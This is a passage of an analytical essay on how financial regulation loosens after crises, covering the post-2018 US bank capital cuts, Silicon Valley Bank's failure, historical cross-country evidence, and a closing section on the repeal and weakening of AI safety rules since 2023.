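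There was a reasonable case for raising the threshold somewhat. Daniel Tarullo, who had led the Fed's regulatory work after the crisis, suggested $100 billion. Barney Frank, who had sponsored the Dodd-Frank Act and later joined the board of Signature Bank, also thought $50 billion was too low. But the fivefold increase, to $250 billion, far exceeded both inflation and economic growth. Prices rose by about 15 percent between 2010 and 2018, which would have raised the threshold to $58 billion. Keeping pace with the whole economy would have raised it to about $69 billion. The Congressional Budget Office expected the 2018 law to make the failure of a large bank slightly more likely.

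The Federal Reserve used its discretion in October 2019, when it adopted rules that sorted large banks into four categories, which it called "tailoring". Most banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets no longer had to meet the liquidity coverage ratio. They would undergo the Fed's stress test every two years instead of every year, and they could ignore losses on unsold bonds when calculating their capital. Governor Lael Brainard cast the only vote against the rules.

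### What the old rules would have meant for Silicon Valley Bank

SVB's assets tripled to $211 billion between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, as technology firms deposited money they had raised from investors. Deposit insurance covered less than a tenth of the deposits. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, as the savings and loans' mortgages had forty years earlier. By the end of 2022, the bank's paper losses, recorded and unrecorded, came to about $17 billion, more than its shareholders' entire stake. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion and asked for another $100 billion the next day.

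Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led its review of SVB's failure, published in April 2023. The review concluded that the older rules would have required SVB to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio and higher capital requirements, undergo stress tests earlier, and plan for its own failure. It estimated that SVB's liquid assets were about 9 percent short of the old requirement in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. Under the older rules, the bank would also have had to subtract about $2 billion of losses from its capital.

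The older requirements might not have saved SVB. About $15 billion of the losses were on bonds that SVB had labelled "held to maturity", and banks could ignore losses on such bonds under the old rules too. The Fed's stress tests in those years were based on a recession with falling interest rates, so they would not have covered the rising rates that hurt SVB. A bank that met the old liquidity requirement still could not have paid out more than four-fifths of its deposits in two days without help. But the older rules would probably have made SVB's managers deal with the shortfall earlier, when they could still have raised capital or sold bonds calmly.

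The failure is more damaging to the reasoning behind the new threshold. Its supporters had assumed that a bank of this size could fail without endangering others, but the government used an emergency power to protect every depositor at SVB and at Signature, which had about $110 billion of assets. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* quotes Barr as writing that the failure had "systemic consequences not contemplated" by the tailoring rules.

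### How much was supervision to blame?

Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) own managers received much of the blame in 2023, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026). But supervisors had enough power to act, even under the looser rules. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Examiners had noticed many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them.

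Barr's review linked this slowness to a change in policy. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In a June letter, members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cite this as confirmation that the Fed's leaders changed its supervisory culture after 2017.

Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision in 2025, wanted a second review of the 2023 bank failures. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* says internal staff carried out the 2023 review with little time and a limited scope. The Fed hired Starling Trust Sciences, and Bowman announced the firm's initial findings in September 2026. Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* reports that the firm blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among the supervisors, not deregulation.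 EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) reports that supervisors had known about SVB's main weaknesses for at least nine months before the bank failed.

This is weaker evidence against the 2019 rules than it may seem. Campbell (2026) reports in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that Starling's preliminary report reassesses three earlier government reviews. Some policy analysts doubted the firm's independence, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Bowman had also voted for the rules in question. Appel (2026) replied in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed* that decisions by the Fed's board had made the failure possible.

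The two explanations are also compatible. Supervisors may avoid confronting a bank because their superiors have asked them to reduce the burden on it, in which case their timidity is itself a form of deregulation. Evidence that examiners were just as slow before 2018 would count against this explanation.

### From a proposed increase to a proposed cut

In July 2023 the Fed and the two other federal bank regulators proposed rules to carry out the last part of Basel III, which would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16 percent. After banks campaigned against the proposal, Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, outlined a revision in 2024 that would have raised requirements for the largest banks by about 9 percent. Neither version took effect. In March 2026 the regulators proposed changes that would instead lower the largest banks' requirements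 by 4.8 percent, including the effect of planned changes to the stress test.

Fading memory can explain only part of this reversal, since the bank failures of 2023 were recent. Powell did mention that almost two decades had passed since the financial crisis, and that experience had shown some rules needed "recalibration". But the reversal followed the 2024 election and Bowman's promotion, which fits Coffee's point that American reforms are fragile because one party can quickly gain control of policy.

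The regulators started with the leverage requirement. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025) explains that the old requirement discouraged large banks from low-risk business such as trading US government bonds. Buying such a bond raises the capital a bank needs under the leverage rule but not under the risk-based rule. The November 2025 rule cut the leverage requirement for the eight largest banking groups from 5 percent to an average of 3.9 percent, and took effect in April 2026.

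How the two kinds of requirement interact matters for everything that followed. Imagine a bank with $100 of assets, which come to $40 after risk weighting, and a risk-based requirement of 10 percent:

| | Before | After the leverage rule | After the March proposals as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based requirement | $4.00 | $4.00 | $3.81 |
| Leverage requirement | $5.00 | $3.90 | $3.70 |
| Capital the bank needs | $5.00 | $4.00 | $3.81 |

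The bank must meet whichever requirement is higher. If the leverage requirement had stayed at 5 percent, the March proposals would have made no difference to this bank. The risk-based requirement was already higher for most of the largest groups, and the regulators estimated that the leverage rule would reduce their requirements by less than 2 percent. Requirements fell further for the banks inside these groups, but rules on the parent company generally stop the freed capital from reaching outside shareholders.

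Regulators had defended the lower leverage requirement partly by saying that the risk-based rules would still hold. Four months later they proposed to weaken those rules too. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Michael Barr (2026) calculates that the leverage rule adds 0.6 percentage points to the March proposals' cut in the largest groups' requirements.

Of the three proposals in March, one would adopt the rest of Basel III with American changes, and another would shrink the surcharge on the eight largest groups. The third would lower the risk weights that most other banks use, which would cut requirements by almost 8 percent for banks with less than $100 billion of assets. On December 1, 2026, Bowman told Congress that the Fed expected to finalize the Basel and surcharge rules shortly, but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge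 Framework* (2026).

### Why the estimates differ

Published figures for the size of the cut vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. Tier 1 capital in the table is CET1 plus some preferred shares.

| Estimate | Type of capital | Banks | Changes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion (3.8%) | CET1 | The largest | The smaller surcharge alone |
| 4.8%, or roughly $42 billion | CET1 | The largest | March proposals and stress test changes |
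| $60 billion (6.0%) | Tier 1 | The eight largest groups | The same, plus the leverage rule |
| $88 billion | CET1 | Probably all banks | March proposals |

The first and third figures are Barr's. His 4.8 percent equals $42 billion if it applies to the same banks as the $33 billion.

The $88 billion figure comes from Kress and his coauthors, who attribute it to the largest banks, but that is hard to reconcile with Barr's numbers. If $33 billion is 3.8 percent of the largest banks' requirement, the whole requirement is about $870 billion, and an $88 billion cut would be 10 percent of it, twice the regulators' estimate. Kress and his coauthors also write that the cut would lower the system's CET1 from 13.4 to 12.9 percent of risk-weighted assets. If $88 billion is half a percent of those assets, they total about $17.6 trillion, which makes sense only for the whole banking system.

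### Stress tests and examiners

A bank's result in the Fed's stress test determines part of its capital requirement, the stress capital buffer. Industry groups sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that it should have to consult the public about the test's scenarios and models. The complaint has some merit, because a bank can hardly contest a requirement based on a model it has never seen.

In September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6 to 1 to invite public comment every year on the stress test's scenarios and major model changes, and to average each bank's last two results (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging starts in 2028. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially altering their overall level (鲍奕龙 [Bao Yilong], *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). One change makes the test stricter for banks with large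 trading businesses. They will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the worse result will count.

Averaging stress test results raises a bank's buffer too slowly when its risks are growing. Suppose a bank would lose 3 percent of its risk-weighted assets in one year's test and 5 percent in the next, because it has made riskier loans. Its buffer would rise only to 4 percent. The buffer would also fall more slowly if the bank later became safer, so averaging need not lower requirements over time. But it leaves them too low when a boom is making banks riskier. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reports that Governor Adriana Kugler voted for the idea in 2025 but worried that it would base requirements on old information.

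The models matter more for the overall level. The Fed calculated that separate changes it proposed to them would have raised banks' capital ratios under stress by an average of 0.29 percentage points, according to *DFAST model changes would boost capital ratios*. Barr, who cast the only vote against the September rules, also expects public consultation to slow the test down. He had some evidence for this by February, when he dissented from the Fed's plan to freeze banks' buffers at "outdated levels" rather than update them with that year's results (Barr 2026, in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*).

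Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, instead thinks the test has become too hollow to set capital requirements, and that supervisors should use it flexibly to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. But this would require confident supervisors, and the Fed has been cutting its supervisory staff. Barr put the cut at more than 30 percent by March 2026.

Bowman wants the remaining examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks and spend less time on paperwork and procedures. In *Modernizing financial regulation*, she argues that SVB's dozens of findings show that "more findings do not equal better supervision". This is a fair reading of the SVB record. It is less clear that fewer examiners will act faster, since the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022 while bank assets grew by 37 percent, according to its 2023 review.

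### Do lower requirements help borrowers?

Supporters of the cuts argue that customers ultimately pay for excess capital. Miran (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, writes that the burden can also hurt the rest of the economy by reducing lending, and he was open to cutting requirements further. Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, argues that the post-crisis increases were necessary but that some requirements on low-risk business are too high.

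A rough calculation suggests that the average effect on borrowers is small. A fall in capital from 13.4 to 12.9 percent would let a bank replace about 50 cents of capital with debt on a $100 loan with a full risk weight. If shareholders expect a return of 12 percent a year and the bank can borrow at 4 percent, that saves the bank about 4 cents a year. The savings could be larger for particular products, such as mortgage servicing, where Bowman's argument is strongest.

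Kress and his coauthors reply that American banks raised their capital substantially between 2009 and 2016 while lending more. This shows that banks can do both, though lending usually recovers after a crisis and might have grown faster with lower requirements. They also point out that banks can pay spare capital to shareholders instead of lending it. In the first quarter of 2026, the largest American banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares.

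The regulators consider the lower level of capital within the optimal range. Kress and his coauthors object that the studies they cite give estimates as high as 31 percent, and that the regulators never explain why they chose a figure from the lower half of the range.

### Old calibrations and new risks

Some of the disagreement is about what to do when a measure turns out higher than its designers expected. The surcharge depends partly on how much a group relies on short-term wholesale funding, borrowing from other financial firms that can quickly withdraw their money. The Fed had intended this funding to account for 20 percent of the groups' scores, but it came to about 30 percent. The March proposal would lower it to 20 percent. Barr thinks the Fed has drawn the wrong conclusion, because the higher score means that banks use more of this dangerous funding than the Fed had thought. Their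 reliance on it grew from about 30 to 40 percent of risk-weighted assets between 2016 and 2024.

Powell argues for a smaller surcharge because a bank should be able to grow along with the economy without facing a higher one. This is a sound objection to measures in fixed dollars, which become stricter each year if nobody updates them. The Fed also plans to adjust its dollar thresholds every five years. But correcting for growth does not by itself justify reducing the weight on risky funding.

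Barr and Kress's group counts more than 20 places where the American Basel III proposal is weaker than the international standard. One concerns trading losses, which a bank can estimate with its own model or a standard formula. Basel III sets a floor at 72.5 percent of the formula's result, so if a bank's model produces a requirement of $5 and the formula produces $10, the bank would need at least $7.25. The American proposal has no such floor, and if the model produced $12, the bank could use the formula's $10 instead. Bowman answers that countries have to adapt Basel III to their own laws, and that the most important American change, banning banks' own models for credit risk, makes requirements higher than those abroad.

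The proposals do correct one weakness that SVB exposed. Banks with more than $100 billion of assets would again have to count losses on bonds they hold for sale, a change that Barr supports. They could still ignore losses on bonds labelled "held to maturity", which made up most of SVB's bond portfolio.

### When lending moves outside the banks

Bowman's other main argument is that strict rules push business into nonbanks, such as mortgage companies and private lending funds, which fall outside most bank regulation. FindKnowDo's *FRB Highlights Broad Reforms to Bank Oversight* reports that she told Congress banks made about 60 percent of American mortgages in 2008 and about 35 percent in 2023. If the same loans end up with firms that regulators have little information about, higher capital at banks may improve the system's safety less than it seems to. The growth of money market funds and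 the later runs on them are a good precedent for this worry.

Kress and his coauthors use a broader measure, banks' share of all credit to households and nonfinancial businesses. That share has been roughly stable since 2000 and rose between 2011 and 2016, while the first Basel III increases were taking effect. Both sets of figures can be right, because banks can lose mortgages and gain other loans. Neither set isolates the effect of capital rules, since banks also left the mortgage business because of lawsuits over old loans and competition from online lenders.

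They add that some of this migration may be desirable. A loan that moves from a bank with $8 of capital per $100 to a fund with $50 is less likely to cause its new owner to fail, provided the fund has not borrowed heavily from banks. If the migration creates a danger, they would extend the rules to nonbanks rather than weaken them for banks.

This is the better remedy in principle, but Congress may refuse it, as it did with money market funds in 1981. Regulators may then have to choose between a strict rule that covers less and less lending and a looser one that covers more. Lowering bank requirements can then make sense, but only if it brings enough lending back to banks to outweigh the thinner cushion at every bank, and the regulators have not shown that it would.

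### Britain and the European Union

Other governments have moved in the same direction, though more cautiously. In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the tier 1 capital that British banks need from about 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets, the first reduction since it set the benchmark in 2015. It had already postponed the last part of Basel III to January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. The European Union applied most of that package in January 2025 but delayed the rules on trading risk, also because American plans were uncertain. Both Barr and Kress's group warn that weak American rules could start a race to the bottom. The delays are early evidence that other regulators hold back when the United States does, although so far they have mostly postponed the standards rather than abandoned them.

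## How regular the pattern is across countries and centuries

Most of the evidence so far comes from the United States, where three large crises in a century are too few to tell a regular pattern from a coincidence. Other countries provide more cases, but many studies of them start with a famous crash and look backwards for rules that had weakened.

### Ten booms since 1720

The broadest historical survey is a 2018 paper by Dagher, an economist at the International Monetary Fund. It follows financial rules through ten booms and crashes: the South Sea Bubble of 1720 and the panic of 1825 in England, the Great Depression, the crises of the 1990s in Japan, Sweden and South Korea, the American dot-com boom, and the housing booms of the 2000s in Ireland, Spain and the United States. Dagher started from Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber's list of the ten greatest bubbles. He dropped the Dutch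 tulip mania, the Mississippi Bubble in France and a sovereign debt crisis, treated the booms of the 2000s separately, and added 1825 to compare two crises in one country.

Dagher defines a policy as procyclical if it helps credit and asset prices grow during a boom and restricts credit during the bust. Supervision is procyclical if it weakens in the boom and tightens afterwards. The term does not imply that the policy was a mistake. Dagher finds procyclical policy in every episode but Sweden's, and in most of them the loosening intensified within five years of the crash. The governing party usually lost power afterwards, and its successors wrote new rules and set up new agencies.

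His cases are weaker evidence that calm caused the loosening. Japan and Sweden freed their markets partly because governments with growing deficits needed to borrow more. South Korea did so after its growth rate fell from 8 or 9 percent to just over 5 percent. These governments wanted money or growth, and might have wanted them just as much if they had remembered the last crisis clearly.

After crashes, governments have loosened some rules while tightening others. In 1826 Parliament let banks more than 65 miles from London have more than six partners, because bigger partnerships could raise more capital. Japan and South Korea gave their markets more freedom after their crises but strengthened supervision.

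### The repeal of the Bubble Act

The South Sea Company, which mostly handled government debt, pushed for the Bubble Act of 1720 because new companies were competing for its investors. The company's shares collapsed within months, but Parliament kept the Act for more than a century.

In the early 1820s, investors were again buying shares in doubtful companies, along with the bonds of new Latin American states. One adventurer raised a £600,000 loan for Poyais, a country he had made up. Some legislators wanted stricter enforcement of the Bubble Act, but many members of Parliament had invested in the new companies or sat on their boards. Parliament repealed the Act in June 1825. A panic followed in the last quarter of the year, and by the end of 1826 almost 10 percent of English banks had failed.

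Dagher relies on the historian Ron Harris, who found that private interests drove most of the 1825 repeal of the Bubble Act. The repeal is therefore a good example of politicians loosening a rule during a boom, but it is weak evidence that loosening causes a bust, because the boom was already three years old and historians disagree about whether the Act still restrained anyone.

### Regulators' staff and budgets

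Dagher also looked at regulators' staffing and spending. Staffing at American financial regulators rose sharply around 1990, when agencies were dealing with failed savings and loans. It then declined almost continuously, and by the mid-2000s it was back to its mid-1980s level. Part of that decline came from the end of the cleanup. Spending, adjusted for inflation, stopped growing in the mid-1990s and did not pick up again until the crisis. The SEC's budget had grown steadily for ten years but levelled off in the late 1990s as the stock market soared.

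Japan's Ministry of Finance lost staff during the 1980s boom, and its supervisors could inspect each bank only once every two or three years. In Spain, staff costs at the central bank dropped between 2004 and 2005, though Dagher cautions against attributing all of the drop to the boom. Ireland is the exception, since its central bank spent more on staff throughout the boom. The Irish government openly favored "light-touch" regulation during the same period, which suggests that an agency can spend more on staff and still demand less of banks.

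### Why Sweden fits least

For decades after the Second World War, Sweden controlled interest rates and limited bank lending. Between 1983 and 1985 it abolished banks' liquidity requirements and the ceilings on interest rates and lending. Lenders then competed for market share, and the price of Stockholm office buildings quadrupled over the 1980s. When prices fell, the seven largest banks lost the equivalent of about 12 percent of a year's national output.

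Sweden also loosened its rules before its crisis, but Dagher finds little evidence that supervision got worse, that private interests dictated the changes or that the government promoted risky lending. Much of the trouble came from Sweden's promise to keep its exchange rate fixed despite high inflation, which the central bank had to raise interest rates to defend. After the crash, the government and opposition cooperated on a rescue. Sweden tightened oversight of its banks but went on liberalizing.

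Dagher suggests that strong institutions and low corruption protected Sweden from the regulatory cycle. Even if they did, Sweden still had a credit boom that ruined its banks, although its officials had respectable reasons for loosening the rules and kept their supervisors in place.

### Two readings of the 1920s

Barr bases his argument that rules weaken in booms on the Depression, the savings and loan crisis and the 2008 crisis. He says the weakening was mostly neglect in the 1920s, mostly deliberate in the 1980s, and a mix of the two before 2008. He mentions a photograph from that last period in which the head of one agency held a chainsaw to show his commitment to cutting rules.

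Dagher's account of the 1920s includes much more deliberate loosening, such as the McFadden Act of 1927, which let national banks open more branches and make longer real estate loans. Barr and Dagher both use the branching rules as evidence for the pattern, but Barr cites how strict the old rules were and Dagher cites their relaxation. Statistical studies leave less room for such choices because they measure rules the same way in every country and year, including years when nothing went wrong.

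### Elections and popular governments

Since 2008 many countries have adopted macroprudential rules, which are meant to protect the financial system as a whole. For example, a regulator may require banks to hold more capital against mortgages during a housing boom. Officials are supposed to tighten these rules when times are good, so the rules are a direct test of whether doing so is politically possible.

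Müller (2019), in *Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation*, studied 221 elections in 58 countries from 2000 to 2014. He concentrated on capital requirements for particular kinds of loan, mainly mortgages and consumer credit, and scored each quarter's changes from −3 (much looser) to 3 (much tighter). The average was 0.011, a slight tightening. The quarter before an election was different:

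| Comparison | Difference in the quarter before an election |
|---|---|
| No adjustment for economic conditions | −0.020 |
| Adjusted for economic and financial conditions | −0.029 |
| Within the same country and year | −0.041 |
| Close elections only, adjusted | −0.053 |
| Other elections, adjusted | −0.005 |

These numbers are small because most quarters have no change. Tightening averages 0.011 a quarter, or about 0.18 over a four-year term, so an election's reduction of 0.029 is about a sixth of the total. Müller found no clear sign that regulators made up for the lost tightening afterwards.

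Before elections, regulators mostly skipped tightening rules rather than loosening existing ones, and the effect was more than twice as large during credit booms. Müller found no evidence that banks' influence explained it. Central bank independence did little to reduce the effect, although it does seem to keep elections from influencing interest rates. The study is good evidence that politics discourages restraint when restraint is most useful. But it does not test whether the skipped tightening led to later crises. Elections also come every few years however well people remember the last crash, so the effect does not show that rules weaken as memories fade.

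Governments may also be reluctant to spoil a boom that makes them popular. Herrera, Ordoñez and Trebesch (2014), in *Political Booms, Financial Crises*, used a risk-rating firm's index of government stability as a stand-in for popularity in 62 countries since 1984. In emerging economies, a rise of one standard deviation in the index over three years increased the yearly chance of a banking crisis from 3.7 to 8.3 percent. They explain this with a model in which restraining a boom reveals to voters that it was unsound, so a government with a shaky reputation lets it continue. In advanced economies, rising popularity did not predict crises.

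Herrera and his coauthors also measured changes in the rules with a 21-point index of financial regulation. In emerging economies, the average fell from 7.3 to 5.9 in the five years before nine major crises. None of 36 banking crises there followed a significant tightening. In advanced economies, though, the index typically rose before a crisis.

This is a serious problem for the pattern, because all ten of Dagher's episodes took place in countries that are now rich, though Herrera and his coauthors class South Korea as an emerging economy. Measurement may explain some of the conflict. The index ends in 2005 and covers things like interest rate controls, state ownership of banks and limits on foreign capital. It could easily miss supervisors who stopped asking hard questions, or markets that grew up outside the rules. Even so, the available measurements count against the pattern in rich countries,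 so the case for it there depends on historians' judgment of what weakened.

### Liberalization and the danger of being halfway

Economists have studied financial liberalization for longer than regulatory cycles. Liberalization means removing controls on interest rates, lending and foreign capital. *The Twin Crises*, by Kaminsky and Reinhart, finds that it usually comes before banking crises and helps predict them. In a later version of the study, it came before about 70 percent of crises.

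That percentage means little without knowing how often liberalization came before quiet periods. Imagine 100 periods, ten of which end in a crisis, and suppose that seven of the ten followed liberalization:

| Quiet periods that followed liberalization | Crisis risk after liberalization | Crisis risk otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 63 of 90 | 10% | 10% |
| 27 of 90 | 21% | 5% |

In the top row, liberalization makes no difference, although it came before 70 percent of the crises. Dagher's survey is weaker still in this respect because all ten of his booms ended badly. His sample could not include places that loosened their rules and prospered. American states, for instance, removed their limits on bank branches without much apparent harm.

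Kaminsky and Reinhart's finding that liberalization helps predict crises is therefore more informative than the 70 percent figure. Glick and Hutchison studied 90 countries from 1975 to 1997 and found that simultaneous banking and currency crises were most common in emerging markets that had liberalized. Still, ending decades of credit controls is a much larger change than cutting a capital requirement by half a percentage point, so these results may not apply to modern bank rules. Reinhart and Rogoff (2008) found that crises were about as frequent in rich countries as in others over two centuries.

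The risk of a banking crisis may rise and then fall as financial regulation gets stricter. In *Regulation, financial crises, and liberalization traps*, Marchionne, Pisicoli and Fratianni (2021) used data on 138 countries from 1996 to 2017, with 219 country-years of banking crisis. They measured strictness from 0 to 100 by inverting the Heritage Foundation's index of financial freedom. A straight-line relationship between strictness and crises was not statistically significant, but a curve fitted well. Risk was highest at a score of 30 to 40 and fell on both sides, so countries at 0 and at 80 faced about the same risk.

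The proposed explanation is that strict rules keep banks out of risky assets, while full freedom lets them diversify. Partial liberalization lets banks buy a few risky assets, but not enough different ones to spread the risk. On this view, loosening is dangerous for a country that starts with a strictness score of 80 and safe for one that starts at 30. Weak institutions raise the risk at every level of strictness.

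The American record fits this curve poorly. The country's score fell from 30 in the 1990s to 10 in the 2000s, which should have moved it from the top of the curve to a safer point just before its worst crisis since the 1930s. The statistical model also adjusts separately for the years 2008 to 2012, so it offers little evidence on whether loosening contributed to that crisis. The index covers state ownership and openness to foreign banks as well as safety rules, so a country could have strict capital requirements and still rate as free. Other broad indexes produced a similar curve, but narrower ones, such as a measure of macroprudential rules, showed no significant effect.

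### Canada, Australia and the shared calm

Canada had no bank failures during the Depression, although it never had a Glass-Steagall Act and had no federal deposit insurance until 1967. Its banks could, however, open branches across the country. Australia averages 10 on Marchionne and his coauthors' scale, which puts it among the most lightly regulated countries in their data. It deregulated in the 1980s, and large loan losses followed in the early 1990s, when two state-owned banks needed rescuing. But the banking system as a whole survived, and no major bank failed in Australia or Canada in 2008.

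These cases suggest that a long calm need not end in a crash and does not require the rules Americans wrote in 1933. They are weaker evidence that light regulation is safe. Both countries have a few large banks, and Marchionne and his coauthors find fewer crises where the five biggest banks hold a larger share of assets. Keeley argued that protected profits made American banks more cautious because their owners had something to lose. Choosing these two countries because they stayed calm also biases the comparison, as does choosing ten booms because they crashed.

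The American quiet period was part of a wider calm. Banking crises were rare in much of the world for 25 years after the Second World War, and one study that Marchionne and his coauthors cite found that they became twice as frequent after 1973. Countries with very different banking laws shared the calm, so the Glass-Steagall Act cannot have been its main cause. Many of these countries also shared steady growth, strict credit controls and limits on moving capital across borders.

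### Why more pages can mean weaker rules

Critics of the deregulation story point out that the volume of American regulation has kept growing. The Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices, ran to 9,500 pages in 1950 and 90,402 in 2024, according to an encyclopedia article on *Crisis and Leviathan*, a book by the economic historian Robert Higgs. Those pages cover every subject from farming to aviation. Researchers at the Mercatus Center, which is generally skeptical of regulation, counted words such as "shall" and "must" in federal financial rules and found that they had also increased in the decade before 2008.

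Such counts refute the claim that the government was dismantling financial regulation across the board, but they don't measure how much the rules restrained anyone. Exemptions add text, and so do repeals, because an agency has to publish and justify them. The SEC's 2004 capital rule for investment banks added written requirements, but the supervision that was meant to come with it achieved little. A count also gives a disclosure form the same weight as a limit on leverage, and it doesn't capture drift.

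### Cycle or ratchet

Higgs argued in his 1987 book that crises permanently enlarge government. As Econlib summarizes it, the American government took on new powers in both world wars and the Depression and gave up many of them afterwards, but never returned to its earlier size. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. This is a ratchet, a change that moves easily in one direction and hardly ever reverses. The history of Glass-Steagall suggests a ratchet in the opposite direction, towards less government.

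Financial rules do not all follow the same path:

| Shape | Course over time | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Looser in calm or under pressure, tighter after a crisis | Savings and loan capital requirements, supervisory staffing, FDIC premiums |
| Downward ratchet | Looser, and never restored | Caps on deposit interest, limits on branching, the ban on bank affiliates in the securities business, Sweden's ceilings on lending |
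| Upward ratchet | Wider after a crisis, and hardly ever withdrawn | Deposit insurance, permanent regulatory agencies |

Some changes are easier to reverse than others. Officials can raise or lower a percentage or a budget without reorganizing the industry. Once firms have merged or built a business around a new freedom, taking it away means breaking them up. Deposit guarantees last because millions of depositors would notice losing them.

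Econlib counts the Dodd-Frank Act as another case of Higgs's ratchet. The retreat since 2018 makes it look more like a cycle, though an incomplete one, because the cuts regulators proposed in 2026 would leave most of the large banks' post-crisis capital increase in place. How far later cuts go will determine whether this is a cycle or an upward ratchet.

If guarantees only grow while limits on risk are alternately tightened and loosened, the public bears more of the risk each time the limits loosen. The American ceiling on deposit insurance rose twentyfold, from $5,000 in 1934 to $100,000 in 1980, while prices rose about sixfold. The 1980 law that raised the ceiling also allowed lower capital requirements for savings and loans. Japan also made its deposit insurance more generous in the 1980s, while it was removing controls on its banks and its supervisors were losing staff.

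## What has happened to AI safety rules since 2023

AI safety rules are about three years old, and none has yet been through a long quiet period. But governments and companies have already repealed, delayed or softened several, some before they took effect. Fading memory of a disaster can't explain changes this early, so the reasons officials and executives gave are worth examining.

### The American order of 2023

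President Biden signed the first broad federal order on AI safety, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on October 30, 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explains that the companies had to keep reporting on their work and on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The initial reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, more than any model was then known to have used.

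The order did not let the government stop a release. It also relied on existing presidential powers, so the next president could end it alone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it.

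The White House gave its reason three days later in *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which called the earlier policies "barriers to American AI innovation". It directed officials to review everything done under the 2023 order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance". It did not discuss the risks that the reporting was meant to reveal or what the companies' reports had shown.

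### State laws and the campaign to override them

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier AI developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

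New York weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law and cut the top fine to $3 million. From January 2027, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will oversee the developers.

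Many Republicans in Congress, with support from large technology companies, wanted to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican lawmakers tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

The administration then tried to do it without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the steps:

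| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 creates a task force to sue states over their AI laws and makes states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money |
| March 20, 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| July 1, 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a statement that federal law overrides state AI laws where the two conflict |

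The main practical complaint in the December order was that companies would face fifty different sets of rules. The March proposal went beyond uniformity. It would have stopped states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026).

None of these steps had overturned a state law by late November 2026, but Colorado had already scaled back its AI Act of 2024, which dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one based mostly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

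Congress has its own bill, the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft, which a safety group criticized for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely cover risk transparency and incident reporting, so the bill would at least stop states from strengthening those provisions. After Democrats won the House in November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard.

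### June 2026: a voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the administration began drafting an order on the security of such models. Trump abandoned a planned signing on May 21 out of concern that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. That article describes the abandoned draft as requiring a 90-day review before release, but IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes the 90 days as voluntary. Depending on which account is right, the final order either dropped a binding requirement or only shortened a voluntary one.

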